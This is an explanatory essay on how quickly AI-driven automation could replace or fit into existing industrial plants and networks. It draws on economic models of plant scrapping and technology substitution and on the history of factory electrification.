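# How fast AI could replace existing industrial infrastructure instead of fitting into it

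## Replacing infrastructure, fitting into it, and building around it

Firms can fit a new technology into the plants and networks they already have, or someone can build new facilities alongside the old ones and move the work there. An old factory or power grid can take decades to change, while a new facility may need only a few years. The age and layout of existing factories, grids and firms will therefore set much of the pace at which advanced AI and the robots it controls enter industry, unless they can do the work from new facilities, in which case the pace will depend more on how fast anyone can build them.

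A car plant in Belgium and a phone plant in China illustrate the difference. In November 2026, Volvo Cars was training its first humanoid robots at its existing plant in Ghent. Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* describes wheeled machines about as tall as a person, which are learning to place components into two fixtures by copying a demonstration. Volvo's manufacturing chief said the humanoid design means the robot "can fit into our production as it is today". Volvo can therefore keep the line as it is, because the robot is shaped roughly like the workers the line was designed for. The robots don't do production work yet, but Volvo plans for them to start in mid-2027. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026), Xiaomi says its phone factory in Changping, Beijing, runs around the clock without production workers on the floor.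 A factory like that doesn't need human workstations, so it doesn't need robots that can work at them.

Volvo is carrying out a retrofit, which means fitting a new technology into an existing plant or network. The incumbent is the plant, network or firm that does the work before the new technology arrives. A bypass does the incumbent's work through new facilities or organisations and leaves the old ones unconverted. Xiaomi's factory would be a bypass if it took orders away from older phone factories. The term comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose *The Bypass Principle* applies it to job tasks and regulations as well as to organisations. Applied to industry, his idea is that a manufacturer's customers and suppliers mostly care about its interfaces, meaning what goes in and what comes out, so a rival that works completely differently inside can take its place.

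Engineers and investors also distinguish brownfield projects, which adapt an existing site, from greenfield projects, which build from scratch. Retrofits are brownfield, and bypasses are usually greenfield, though a new plant may still use an existing road or grid connection.

A retrofit can put a very different process inside an old building. Wu and Hong (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting the 'dark factories'"), found that the Chinese toolmaker Shenyang Machine Tool had converted three workshops to nearly unmanned running. One worker there used to mind one or two machine tools and load them by hand. A workshop manager said the automated line had raised productivity by 50%, though that is the company's own figure. As an example of a lighter retrofit, Ecns.cn's *Humanoid robots join the workforce at auto parts factory in Hangzhou* (2026) shows some of the nearly 20 humanoids that load and unload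 parts along a production line. It is less clear whether such robots are worth their cost. BMW is field-testing humanoids at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) cites experts who warn that the efficiency gains may fall short of what proponents claim.

Much of the difficulty lies in complements, the things a technology needs in order to be useful, such as a redesigned building, a trained worker or a power line. In Ghent, the robots still have to learn to handle several parts at once, move around the floor and exchange signals with the plant's other automation. The essayist Gwern similarly argues that companies have built their processes around humans as the basic unit and must rethink those processes before they can exploit automation. Companies that retrofit a plant add complements piecemeal around whatever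 is already there, while those that build a new one can design the complements together but have to pay for all of them.

### When an owner scraps a working plant

An old plant can keep running long after a better one becomes available. The economist W. E. G. Salter explained why in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). An owner scraps a working plant only when its avoidable running cost exceeds the full cost, including capital, of producing the same thing in a new one.

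The asymmetry comes from sunk cost, money already spent on a plant that closing it would not recover. Suppose an old plant makes a unit of output for $60 in wages, fuel, materials and upkeep. A new plant would run at $50 a unit, but its owner would also have to recover $30 a unit for the building and machines, so its full cost is $80. Replacing the old plant would save $60 and cost $80. The old plant stays, even though the new one is cheaper to run and an engineer might prefer it in every respect. What the owner once paid for the old plant appears nowhere in the sum. (Its resale value would, if the land or machines could fetch a price elsewhere.)

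Now suppose the full cost of the new plant falls to $55. Each unit from the old plant then costs $5 more than one from the new plant would, so the owner should scrap the old plant as soon as a replacement is ready. That may take years because of the construction lag, the time between paying for new capacity and getting output from it.

A bypass can close an old plant even if its owner never does this arithmetic, disagrees with it, or doesn't want to change anything. Zakariah (1991), restating Salter's theory in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity*, distinguishes deliberate replacement by an owner from the pressure of market prices. While the full cost of production in a new plant is $80 a unit, competitors build one only if the product sells for about $80. At that price the old plant earns $20 a unit over its $60 running cost, so old and new plants operate side by side. Once new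 plants can produce at a full cost of $55, the price falls towards $55, and below $60 the old plant loses money on every unit. This depends on competition, since a regulated monopoly, a tariff or a subsidy can hold the price up and keep the old plant open.

How long a plant survives under this rule depends on how fast new plants improve. Myers and Nakamura (1980), in *Energy and Pollution Effects on Productivity*, worked this out in a model that follows Salter's. Let *p* be the price of the product when the plant opens, *c* the plant's running cost per unit, and *a* the yearly rate at which technical progress lowers the price. The plant closes after *n* years, when the price has fallen to its running cost:

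*p* · exp(−*an*) = *c*, so *n* = ln(*p*/*c*) / *a*

The new plant in the example opens when the price is $80 and costs $50 to run. If progress lowers the price by 3% a year, the plant lasts between 15 and 16 years. If progress unexpectedly speeds up to 20% a year just after it opens, the plant lasts a little over two years. An investor who expected this would demand a higher starting price or not build. Fast progress can therefore delay investment as well as shorten the life of existing plants.

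Myers and Nakamura deliberately keep their model simple by assuming that machines never wear out, that managers are equally good everywhere, that everyone knows the best technique and that investment produces results immediately. They also assume that an owner can choose any mix of labour and equipment before building a plant but cannot change it afterwards, which economists call "putty-clay". A jump in wages or energy prices therefore hurts an existing plant more than a new one, whose designers can use less of whatever has become more expensive, so old plants close early.

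Zakariah's figures for Malaysia are consistent with that theory. From 1978 to 1987, wages there roughly doubled, while the cost of materials rose by about a third. Zakariah compared the average techniques of 1978 and 1983 at the same prices and found that the older techniques cost more and, in most sectors, used more labour. These figures are national averages by sector, so they illustrate the theory but don't test whether individual owners followed it.

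A successful retrofit makes a later bypass harder. Suppose the owner of the $60 plant can spend $5 a unit on new equipment that lowers its running cost to $50. The retrofit is worth doing because $55 is less than $60. Once the equipment is installed, the $5 is also sunk, and a new plant's full cost has to be below $50 instead of $60. However, Myers and Nakamura, who had studied energy use and water pollution in manufacturing, write that the largest changes in production come from new plants replacing old ones, not from alterations to existing plants. They give no figures for this claim, and the Shenyang workshops are an exception.

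### Wearing out, early scrapping and being outgrown

Old capital can lose its place by wearing out, so that owners have to replace it anyway. Owners can also scrap it early, when Salter's comparison favors replacing it. Or the old plants can keep working while the industry adds so much new capacity that they become a small part of the total.

Wear-out and growth combine in a simple formula. Call all the buildings, machines and networks in use at a given time the capital stock, and suppose that it grows at a rate *g* a year. Suppose also that a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year, and that from some starting date all new capacity uses the new technology. After *t* years the surviving old capacity is exp(−δ*t*) of what it was, while the whole stock is exp(*gt*) times as large as it was. Dividing one by the other gives the old technology's share:

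old share = exp(−(δ + *g*)*t*)

If δ is 3.3% a year, which corresponds to an average life of about 30 years, half the stock is new after about 13 years when *g* is 2% and after about one year when *g* is 70%. National economies grow far more slowly than 70% a year, but some models of a robot industry that builds more robots allow such rates.

In the slow case, the old capacity's share of the total falls mainly because old capacity wears out. In the fast case, its share halves in one year almost entirely because the total doubles, while about 97% of the old capacity is still standing.

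The formula rests on assumptions that real industries break in both directions:

- **Wear-out does not depend on age.** Actual plants tend to retire when they are old. If every plant lasted exactly 30 years and their ages were evenly spread, half the stock would be new after about 11 years. If all the plants had opened just before the starting date, it would take 30.
- **All new capacity uses the new technology.** If only four-fifths of it does, the halfway point moves from 13 years to between 18 and 19. If only half of it does, the new technology never gets past half.
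- **Suppliers can deliver whatever the industry orders.** This is doubtful at the start. Mercure, in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, treats technologies like populations with births and deaths, in which makers expand their factories out of the proceeds of earlier sales. A young technology with few sales can only grow from a small base, which helps to produce the slow beginning of the familiar S-shaped curve of adoption.
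- **Nobody scraps or retrofits a plant early.** Early scrapping would speed up the change, and so would retrofits that count as new capacity.

*g* also depends on the technology. In Myers and Nakamura's model, cheaper production lowers the price, which brings in more buyers, and the extra demand requires more new plants. The more strongly buyers respond to price, the more the industry can change by growing. An industry with flat or falling demand has to wait for its old plants to wear out, or for new ones to become cheap enough to justify scrapping the old ones early.

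### How long industrial capital lasts

The value of δ varies a lot between kinds of asset. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses a list of average service lives to estimate the country's capital stock. The table shows some of these service lives, from a version of the list from about 2012. The last column applies the formula above, with δ equal to one divided by the service life, and growth at 2% a year.

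| Asset | Service life (years) | Years until half the stock is new |
|---|---|---|
| Railway structures other than track | 54 | 18 |
| Electric power structures | 45 | 16 |
| Electrical transmission and distribution equipment | 33 | 14 |
| Steam engines and turbines | 32 | 14 |
| Factory buildings | 31 | 13 |
| Wind and solar structures | 30 | 13 |
| Metalworking machinery in primary metals, such as steel | 27 | 12 |
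| Metalworking machinery in car making | 14 | 8 |
| Off-the-shelf software | 3 | 2 |

Owners replace software many times during the life of the building that houses it, and a car plant goes through about two generations of machine tools. Each change of machinery is a chance to retrofit, but owners have far fewer chances to start again with a new building and grid connection.

These service lives are rough estimates. BEA took most of its figures for buildings from US Treasury studies from the 1960s and 1970s, and most of those for equipment from industry studies from the 1970s to the 1990s. It holds many of them constant over time, so those figures would not reflect a recent wave of early scrapping. The figures are meant to reflect what owners actually did, so they presumably include some scrapping due to obsolescence, at the pace of progress in those decades.

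BEA also publishes depreciation rates, but they are a poor substitute for δ because they measure how fast an asset's price falls with age. For metalworking machines in car making, the depreciation rate is 14% a year, while a 14-year life implies that owners retire about 7% of the machines each year. Giandrea, Meyer and Powers, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, warn that the official depreciation rates rest mainly on research from the early 1980s and may be out of date.

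The parts of a plant also last for different lengths of time, which an average lifetime doesn't show. Statkraft, the Norwegian power company, estimates that a hydropower station's control systems often need replacing after 20 years, while transformers can last 50 and rock tunnels can last forever. The company planned to keep its Nore I station, which dates from 1928, until it was almost 100 years old. There were several chances to install better controls in that time, but anyone who wanted a different kind of power station would have had to wait about a century or build somewhere else.

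### What "fast" can mean

People who disagree about how quickly a technology will take over are sometimes talking about different events. First use is the earliest of these and the easiest to observe. The robots in Ghent have not quite reached it, since they are still in training, and those in Hangzhou are past it. We can't infer much from either case about how many factories will follow.

A new technology reaches majority share later, when it does more than half of the work. In data reproduced by Mercure, the share of petrol cars passed that of horses around 1915, while the total number of vehicles was growing exponentially. Cars therefore gained share partly by growing faster than horses, as well as by replacing them. Researchers often measure the middle of such a change by its takeover time, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final share.

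The old system can take much longer to disappear than the new technology takes to reach half the stock. If 3.3% of the old stock wears out each year and the total stock grows 2% a year, the new technology reaches half the stock in 13 years, but needs about 43 years to reach 90% and 87 to reach 99%. With growth of 70% a year, these times fall to about one, three and six years. After six years, the old plants would make up only about 1% of the stock, but about four-fifths of their original capacity would still exist. Whether they kept running would depend on Salter's comparison of running cost with market price. Plants with a running cost of $60 a unit would stay open at a market price of $80 and close at $55.

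## How the speed of replacement is measured

Most estimates of takeover time use a model from Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971). They looked at pairs of technologies that meet the same need, such as soap and synthetic detergent, and assumed that once the newer one has a few percent of the market, it will take the rest along an S-shaped curve.

Let *f* be the new technology's share, *t*₀ the date at which it reaches half, and *k* the speed of the change:

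*f* / (1 − *f*) = exp(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))

The left-hand side is the ratio of the new technology's market share to the old one's. It equals 1/9 when the new technology has 10% of the market and 9 when it has 90%, so it grows 81-fold in between. The takeover time is therefore Δt = ln 81 / *k*, or about 4.4 / *k*. The ratio forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes the model easy to check against data.

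Fisher and Pry fitted 17 substitutions this way. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, lists them, and the table shows eight.

| Substitution | Takeover time (years) | Year of half share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Electric-arc for open-hearth speciality steel | 47 | 1947 |
| Water-based for oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
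| Plastic for hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 |
| Synthetic for natural tyre fibres | 17.5 | 1948 |
| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |

Detergent was faster still, replacing soap in the US in about nine years. The data mostly lie close to the straight line. Rubber departs from it the most, because of the effort to promote synthetic rubber during the Second World War.

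Some of these figures were partly forecasts. In 1971 the halfway date for plastic in cars was still ten years away, and cars are still made mostly of metal. The figure for the basic oxygen furnace also looks short, since *Dynamics of Energy Technologies and Global Change* (Grubler, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1999) gives about 20 years for the US and the UK. Fisher and Pry compared the furnace only with the open-hearth process, although other steelmaking methods were also competing, which may explain part of the gap.

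A small error in measuring a machine's share of the work can change this kind of forecast by several years. Suppose a new type of machine does 5% of the work in an industry, and 12% three years later. The ratio of new to old has risen from 0.053 to 0.136, so *k* is about 0.32. The takeover time is then about 14 years, and the machine reaches half the market about 9 years after the first reading. A survey could easily be wrong by two percentage points. If the second reading is 10% instead, *k* falls to 0.25, the takeover time rises to about 18 years, and the machine reaches half the market about 12 years after the first reading.

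Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) point out in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* that two data points are enough to fix the logistic curve and that more only reduce the noise, but they consider 20 years of data an excellent base. Forecasts of how a recent AI system will spread have to rely on much less data.

### First-time buyers and several competitors

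The Bass model, which is popular in marketing, produces a similar S-shaped curve but leaves the old technology out. It describes how many of the eventual users have adopted a product so far. Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues (2026), in *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption*, explain that it combines an external influence, such as advertising, with word of mouth. If *F* is the fraction of eventual users who have already adopted, the model is usually written as

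d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

where *p* is the strength of advertising and *q* that of word of mouth. With *p* at zero, this is the Fisher-Pry curve with *k* equal to *q*. Advertising lets a product start from nothing, while the Fisher-Pry curve needs a small share to start from. The Bass model suits a product that people buy for the first time, but it can't tell us whether they have stopped using something else.

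Neither model covers a market in which three or four technologies compete at once, as wood, coal, oil and gas did in the 20th century. If each growing technology followed its own Fisher-Pry curve, their shares could add up to more than 100%. Marchetti and colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria dealt with this by giving the oldest technology that is still growing whatever share the others leave. Every other technology follows its own curve, up or down. As newer technologies expand, the oldest growing one slows and eventually declines along a curve of its own.

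They examined about 300 cases, mostly in energy, and the curves fit the data well. In one test, they used only world energy data from 1900 to 1920 to project each fuel's share 50 years ahead. The largest error was about 7%, for natural gas, despite a depression and a world war in between. An energy source typically took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market.

The regularity had survived the Second World War, but it was still not safe to extrapolate. Wilson and Grubler (2011), in *Lessons from the History of Technology and Global Change*, fitted curves to world energy shares from 1850 to 1975 and found that the changes slowed markedly after 1975, largely because power stations went on burning coal. The 1978 projections also showed nuclear power growing well into the 21st century, but by 1999 Grubler and colleagues wrote that plans for new reactors had fallen so sharply that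 nuclear power might already be near its ceiling.

Peterka gives an economic reason why the curves are often smooth. He assumes that in the long run an industry pays for its own expansion, so the technology with lower costs earns more and grows faster. The speed of substitution then depends on the difference in production costs, the investment needed per unit of capacity, and the growth rate of the whole market. Year-to-year fluctuations in these factors mostly average out.

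In this model, outside money matters mainly at the start, because it determines how large the new technology is when it begins to cover its own costs. It can speed up replacement considerably if the technology is profitable but needs heavy investment. A bypass with rich backers could therefore skip some of the slow early part of the curve. The model doesn't cover a technology that investors keep subsidising for decades.

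### How long technologies take to arrive

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, a wait that takeover time does not include. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the adoption lag in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008) for 15 technologies, including ships, railways, telephones, cars and the internet, across 166 countries. The average was 47 years and the median 35. The published version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45 years.

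One method infers when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its growth curve there, because most countries have no available record of first use. In the underlying model, a country keeps adding newer versions of the technology. The first few versions increase use much more than later ones, so growth is steep at first and then flattens. If a country's curve is still steep, the technology probably arrived recently. For steam and motor ships, the curves imply adoption in 1813 in the US, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Measured from the first US steamboat patent in 1788, the estimated lag was 25 years for the US and 171 for Nigeria.

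This indirect method often fails. Comin and Hobijn dropped nearly a third of the estimates because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. Some countries' data were too noisy to show the curvature, and others' data began long after the technology had arrived.

In the 2008 estimates, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 119 years for steam and motor ships, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. They summarise the change as a fall in the lag from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000. For the two phone networks invented after 2000,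 they estimate lags of seven years for 3G and two for 4G.

The most recent figures probably exaggerate the change. 4G came into use in 2009 and the data on it end in 2023, so the average leaves out countries that took more than 14 years to adopt it. This problem is much smaller for old technologies, and lags were already getting shorter among those. Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues found that, among technologies invented before 1990, the lag was about 0.9% shorter for each later year of invention. New technologies therefore probably do arrive sooner than they used to, but they don't necessarily replace older ones any faster. A country can have its first electric cars within a few years and still have mostly petrol cars decades later.

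### Horses, canals, railways and roads

Grubler and colleagues at IIASA report takeover times for 265 cases of diffusion in the US, ranging from farm machinery to literacy. The average was 41 years, which matches the average adoption lag of Fink and colleagues only by coincidence. Half the cases took less than 30 years, and 7% took a century or more.

Cars replacing horses is one of the fast cases. The takeover time was 12 years in the US, 15 in France and 16 in the UK, measured by the number of vehicles on the road. But it was 60 years in the US when measured by the car's share of all motorised passenger travel. The first measure covers cars replacing carriages on the same trips. The second covers a much larger change, in which Americans surfaced their roads, built filling stations and pipelines, and began to travel in ways that horses had not allowed. Someone using the car as a precedent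 for AI could honestly cite either number, depending on which task they think AI will take over.

The main period of growth for transport networks such as canals, railways and surfaced roads lasted 50 to 60 years. The takeover time for railway growth was 47 years in France and 60 years worldwide. In the US, canals reached their greatest length in 1851, at about 6,500 km, and railways in 1929, at 490,000 km. US surfaced roads were approaching a ceiling of roughly 6 million km when Grubler and colleagues were writing. The three networks followed one another at intervals of about half a century.

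Railways took traffic from canals and stagecoaches largely by bypassing them, but this was still slow. A railway is of limited use until it connects most of the places people want to go, and building all those connections takes time. A new technology that can use an existing network avoids much of this work. Nuclear power spread fairly quickly at first because it could feed the existing electricity grid, and diesel locomotives replaced steam ones in about 12 years on the same tracks.

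From cases like these, Grubler and colleagues conclude that long-lived technologies in interlocking networks spread most slowly. In their account, a larger advantage over the old technology speeds up the change, while a larger market, the need for new infrastructure and dependence on other technologies slow it down. Railways, power grids and buildings also take a long time to wear out, which adds to the delay. Even a better technology can struggle to enter, because the old network's parts fit each other but not the new technology.

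It is hard to say how far the evidence supports this explanation. The paper's scores for the four factors are judgements, presumably made knowing how long each case had taken. In its table, the slow cases mostly have larger advantages over the old technology than the fast ones do, perhaps because the biggest improvements tend to need the biggest systems. The explanation also doesn't seem to cover some of the slow cases. Water-based house paint, for example, had a takeover time of 43 years, although it needs no network and anyone could switch by buying a different tin. I think it is reasonable to expect technologies that need their own network to be slow, but others may be slow too.

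### Late adopters

Countries that adopt a technology late tend to adopt it faster, but often to a lesser extent. The car's share of passenger travel took about 60 years to grow in the US, about 30 in Europe and about 20 in Japan. In the US it peaked at over 90%, while in Europe it was levelling off at about 70%. A lower ceiling shortens the takeover time because the share has less far to grow, but this explains only part of the difference between the US and Europe. Between 10% and 90% of the ceiling, the car's share grew by about 1.2 percentage points a year in the US and 1.9 in Europe.

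Wilson and Grubler found the same pattern in the growth of eight energy technologies, including refineries, wind turbines and jet aircraft. Wherever they had data, growth took less time in later regions than in the first. The only exception to the sequence was coal power in the last group of countries, and they attribute this to South Africa's early turn to its own coal under apartheid.

Late adopters can copy designs that others have spent decades improving, and they start when prices have fallen. They may stop at a lower level of use because the next technology is already available. Europe and Japan, for example, had fast trains and aircraft while car travel was still growing. The first country to adopt a technology has also had longer to arrange its cities and habits around it.

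The evidence that later adopters reach lower ceilings is weaker than the evidence that their adoption grows faster. Wilson and Grubler cite figures of 1.2 to 1.3 mobile phones per person in Finland and Sweden, which adopted them early, and about 0.85 in the US and Japan, which adopted them later. Both the US and Japan have since passed one subscription per person, so 0.85 was not a ceiling. Broader data do point to lower ceilings, however. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) covers 25 technologies over two centuries and finds that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon they adopt a technology but widened in how much they eventually use it.

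Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies about 53% as intensively as rich ones. Mobile networks are an exception, with an estimate of 135% for 4G. But that figure is based on the number of people within reach of a 4G signal, which is weak evidence of how many use it.

### Four patterns of substitution

A single S-shaped curve can't describe an old technology that stays in wide use for years and then is quickly replaced. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, who study business strategy, try to explain why the pace of replacement varies. They ask whether the new technology still lacks many complements and whether the old one can still improve much, which gives four combinations. Scialla and colleagues describe Adner and Kapoor's examples of each.

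| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology has much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **New technology lacks few complements** | Fast replacement ("creative destruction"): inkjet for dot-matrix printers | Long coexistence ("robust coexistence"): hybrid and conventional cars |
| **New technology lacks many complements** | Delay, then fast replacement ("illusion of resilience"): GPS for paper maps | Slowest replacement ("robust resilience"): radio tags for barcodes |

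An inkjet printer could plug into the same computer as a dot-matrix printer, so little slowed its adoption. Satellite navigation needed digital maps and cheap receivers before it was much use to drivers. Paper maps could hardly be improved, but they seemed safe until those arrived. Barcodes have lasted longer because radio tags need new equipment throughout a supply chain, and because barcode systems have kept improving.

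Retrofits can therefore help an incumbent survive by lowering its running cost, as in Salter's comparison, and by narrowing the gap in quality. Sailing ships improved a great deal after steamships began to compete with them in the 1850s. Grubler and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements delayed the end of sail by about a decade.

Adner and Kapoor tested their framework on ten changes of technology between 1972 and 2009 in lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, and report strong support for it. But they studied only one industry, and its few expert customers differ from car drivers or shopkeepers. The cause of a pattern is also hard to identify from the curve alone. Scialla and colleagues built a simulation in which users need repeated contact with a new technology to learn it and drop whatever they don't use often enough. The simulation has no complements,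 prices or improvements to the old technology, yet it can produce all four patterns. To tell a missing complement from slow learning, a researcher would need data on what individual users try, keep and abandon.

When a new technology's market share is small and flat, the technology may be stuck, or it may need only one more complement before it takes over. In such cases, counting complements is a better way to forecast than extending the curve, though it takes considerable judgement to know which ones are essential.

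### Where the numbers can mislead

The measured length of a transition can change several-fold depending on the start date. Wilson and Grubler define a technology's formative phase as the time from its first commercial use until new units reach a tenth of their eventual maximum size. For wind power in Denmark, this phase lasted 15 years counting from the modern turbines of the 1970s, but about 100 counting from the first wind generators of the 1880s. They also cite a study that found British energy transitions took about 50 years on average from first sale to dominance, but about 100 from invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars had competed with petrol ones at the start of the twentieth century.

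Takeover time avoids this problem by starting at 10% of the final share, but it leaves out everything before that. Coal power's formative phase lasted about 50 years, and builders installed more than 775 small units in that time. Nuclear power's formative phase lasted about ten years and included only 25 units. The rush to larger reactors then contributed to complexity and rising costs, which suggests a short formative phase isn't always a good sign.

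A new machine's share of sales rises well before its share of the stock, meaning all the machines in use. In the first worked example above, the takeover time in sales is 14 years. If 3.3% of the industry's machines wear out each year and the total stock grows by 2% a year, the new machine makes up only about 10% of the stock when it reaches half of sales. It reaches half the stock about 14 years later, and its takeover time in the stock is about 44 years. Estimates of takeover time for the same change can therefore differ by three decades, depending on whether they measure sales or stock. AI adoption figures have a similar problem when they count every firm that uses AI at all, whether AI does 1% of the firm's work or most of it.

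Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow the usual S-shaped curve when the data include how much people use them. The total number of phone calls or tonnes shipped can keep growing long after every possible user has adopted the technology. The Fisher-Pry model is better suited to shares of a fixed task, which can't go above 100%.

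The ceiling is usually unknown when a forecast would be most useful. In the worked example, the machine's share rose from 5% to 12% in three years. Curves fitted to those two readings put the share two years after the second reading at about 20% if the machine can eventually do all the work, and about 19% if it can only ever do half. Hardly any survey could detect that difference. Ten years after the first reading, the forecasts are 56% and 39%, and in the second case the share never reaches 50%.

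The samples also consist almost entirely of technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had adopted widely, and a takeover time only exists for a technology that took over. We can't use such data to estimate how often a technology with 5% of a market goes on to win it. That would require following every technology that reached 5%, including those that stalled or disappeared. Early electric cars would be among them. They lost to petrol cars, whose growing network of pipelines and filling stations made it harder for them to compete.

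## Electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges: new machines inside old systems

American manufacturers began to use electric motors in 1883, but steam engines and water wheels still drove most of their machines 25 years later. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, was testing automatic exchanges in the early 1900s but still had a manual one in 1978. In both cases, the new machine replaced only one part of a system, and engineers had designed the rest around the old machine. Much of the gain came only when owners changed the rest too, and owners whose old systems still worked had good reasons to wait.

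### Shafts and belts

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove every machine. The engine turned long metal "line shafts", about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and from those to the machines. Other belts ran up through holes in the ceiling to drive the floor above.

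Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant moving work back and forth across the building. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped. The belts also blocked the light, spread grease and dust, and left no room for overhead cranes.

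### From one motor to hundreds

The first electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor worked as before. For factories that needed a lot of power and had no such dam nearby, a large steam engine was usually still cheaper.

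During the 1890s, some engineers divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's proposal for 17 motors on the ceiling, although it was the most expensive bid. With group drive, a manager could stop one department while the others kept running, and an architect could put departments in separate wings. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs, too little to persuade most owners to replace a working steam engine.

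The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work required, and cranes could move materials overhead. New factories could have a single storey and lighter walls because they no longer had to support the shafting. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing floor area. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often found that output had risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. These reports were made to engineering meetings, and firms with disappointing results may have been less willing to speak.

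Unit drive still took decades to spread, mostly because of practical obstacles rather than ignorance. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so giving each its own motor often required five to seven times as much total capacity as sharing one. Manufacturers also had to redesign machine tools, which had been built for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Electricity from utilities was not widely available either. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it.

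The table shows electric motors' share of the capacity for driving machines in US manufacturing, with two productivity indexes that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
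| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

A Fisher-Pry curve through motors' 1909 and 1929 shares of capacity gives a takeover time of about 37 years and passes within about one percentage point of the 1919 share. Between 1899 and 1919, motors' share rose from almost nothing to more than half, but output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year and output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by about half.

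The electric share is a poor guide to how many factories had changed their methods, because a motor turning an old line shaft counts the same as motors on separate machines. It probably also overstates the work that motors did by 1929, because unit drive needed much more motor capacity for the same machines. Devine dates the general spread of unit drive to the years after the First World War, but relies on indirect evidence such as textbooks and engineers' debates. Some older plants never made the change. A shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its line shaft until 1962.

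### Paul David and the 1920s

In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David treated electrification as a precedent for computers, which seemed to have done little for productivity by the late 1980s. He argued that the benefits of electricity came only once manufacturers built new factories. Scrapping steam- and water-powered plants that still worked made no sense, so the best electric factories appeared first in industries with booming demand, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. In other industries, manufacturers built them only as old buildings wore out. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design such factories, and they could learn only as fast as manufacturers paid for new ones.

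In David's account, group drive could even make productivity look worse for a time. Owners often added motors but kept the old engines and belts as spare capacity, so a factory had more capital without much more output. That would help explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919.

David compared industries by total factor productivity, which is output relative to combined inputs. He counted purchased energy as an input alongside the usual labour and capital. Productivity growth tended to speed up more in industries that installed more electric motor capacity in the 1920s. For manufacturing as a whole, annual productivity growth was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and the growth of motor capacity could account for about half of that increase.

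Such a correlation doesn't show how much the motors themselves contributed. An industry with strong demand would build new factories, which would have new machine tools and production methods as well as new motors. Ford's moving assembly line, for example, spread in the same decade. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

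David later put more weight on other causes, but *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) still treats electrification as central, partly because productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. That suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions. The exception was transport equipment, which had already made unusually large gains in the 1910s. Those early gains fit David's account because the industry was among the first to adopt modern electric factories, although Ford's assembly line is an obvious alternative explanation.

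But David and Wright also point to the labour market. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, until war and then legislation cut it off. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour, to choose workers carefully and to keep them. Reorganising the factory and reorganising the workforce reinforced each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

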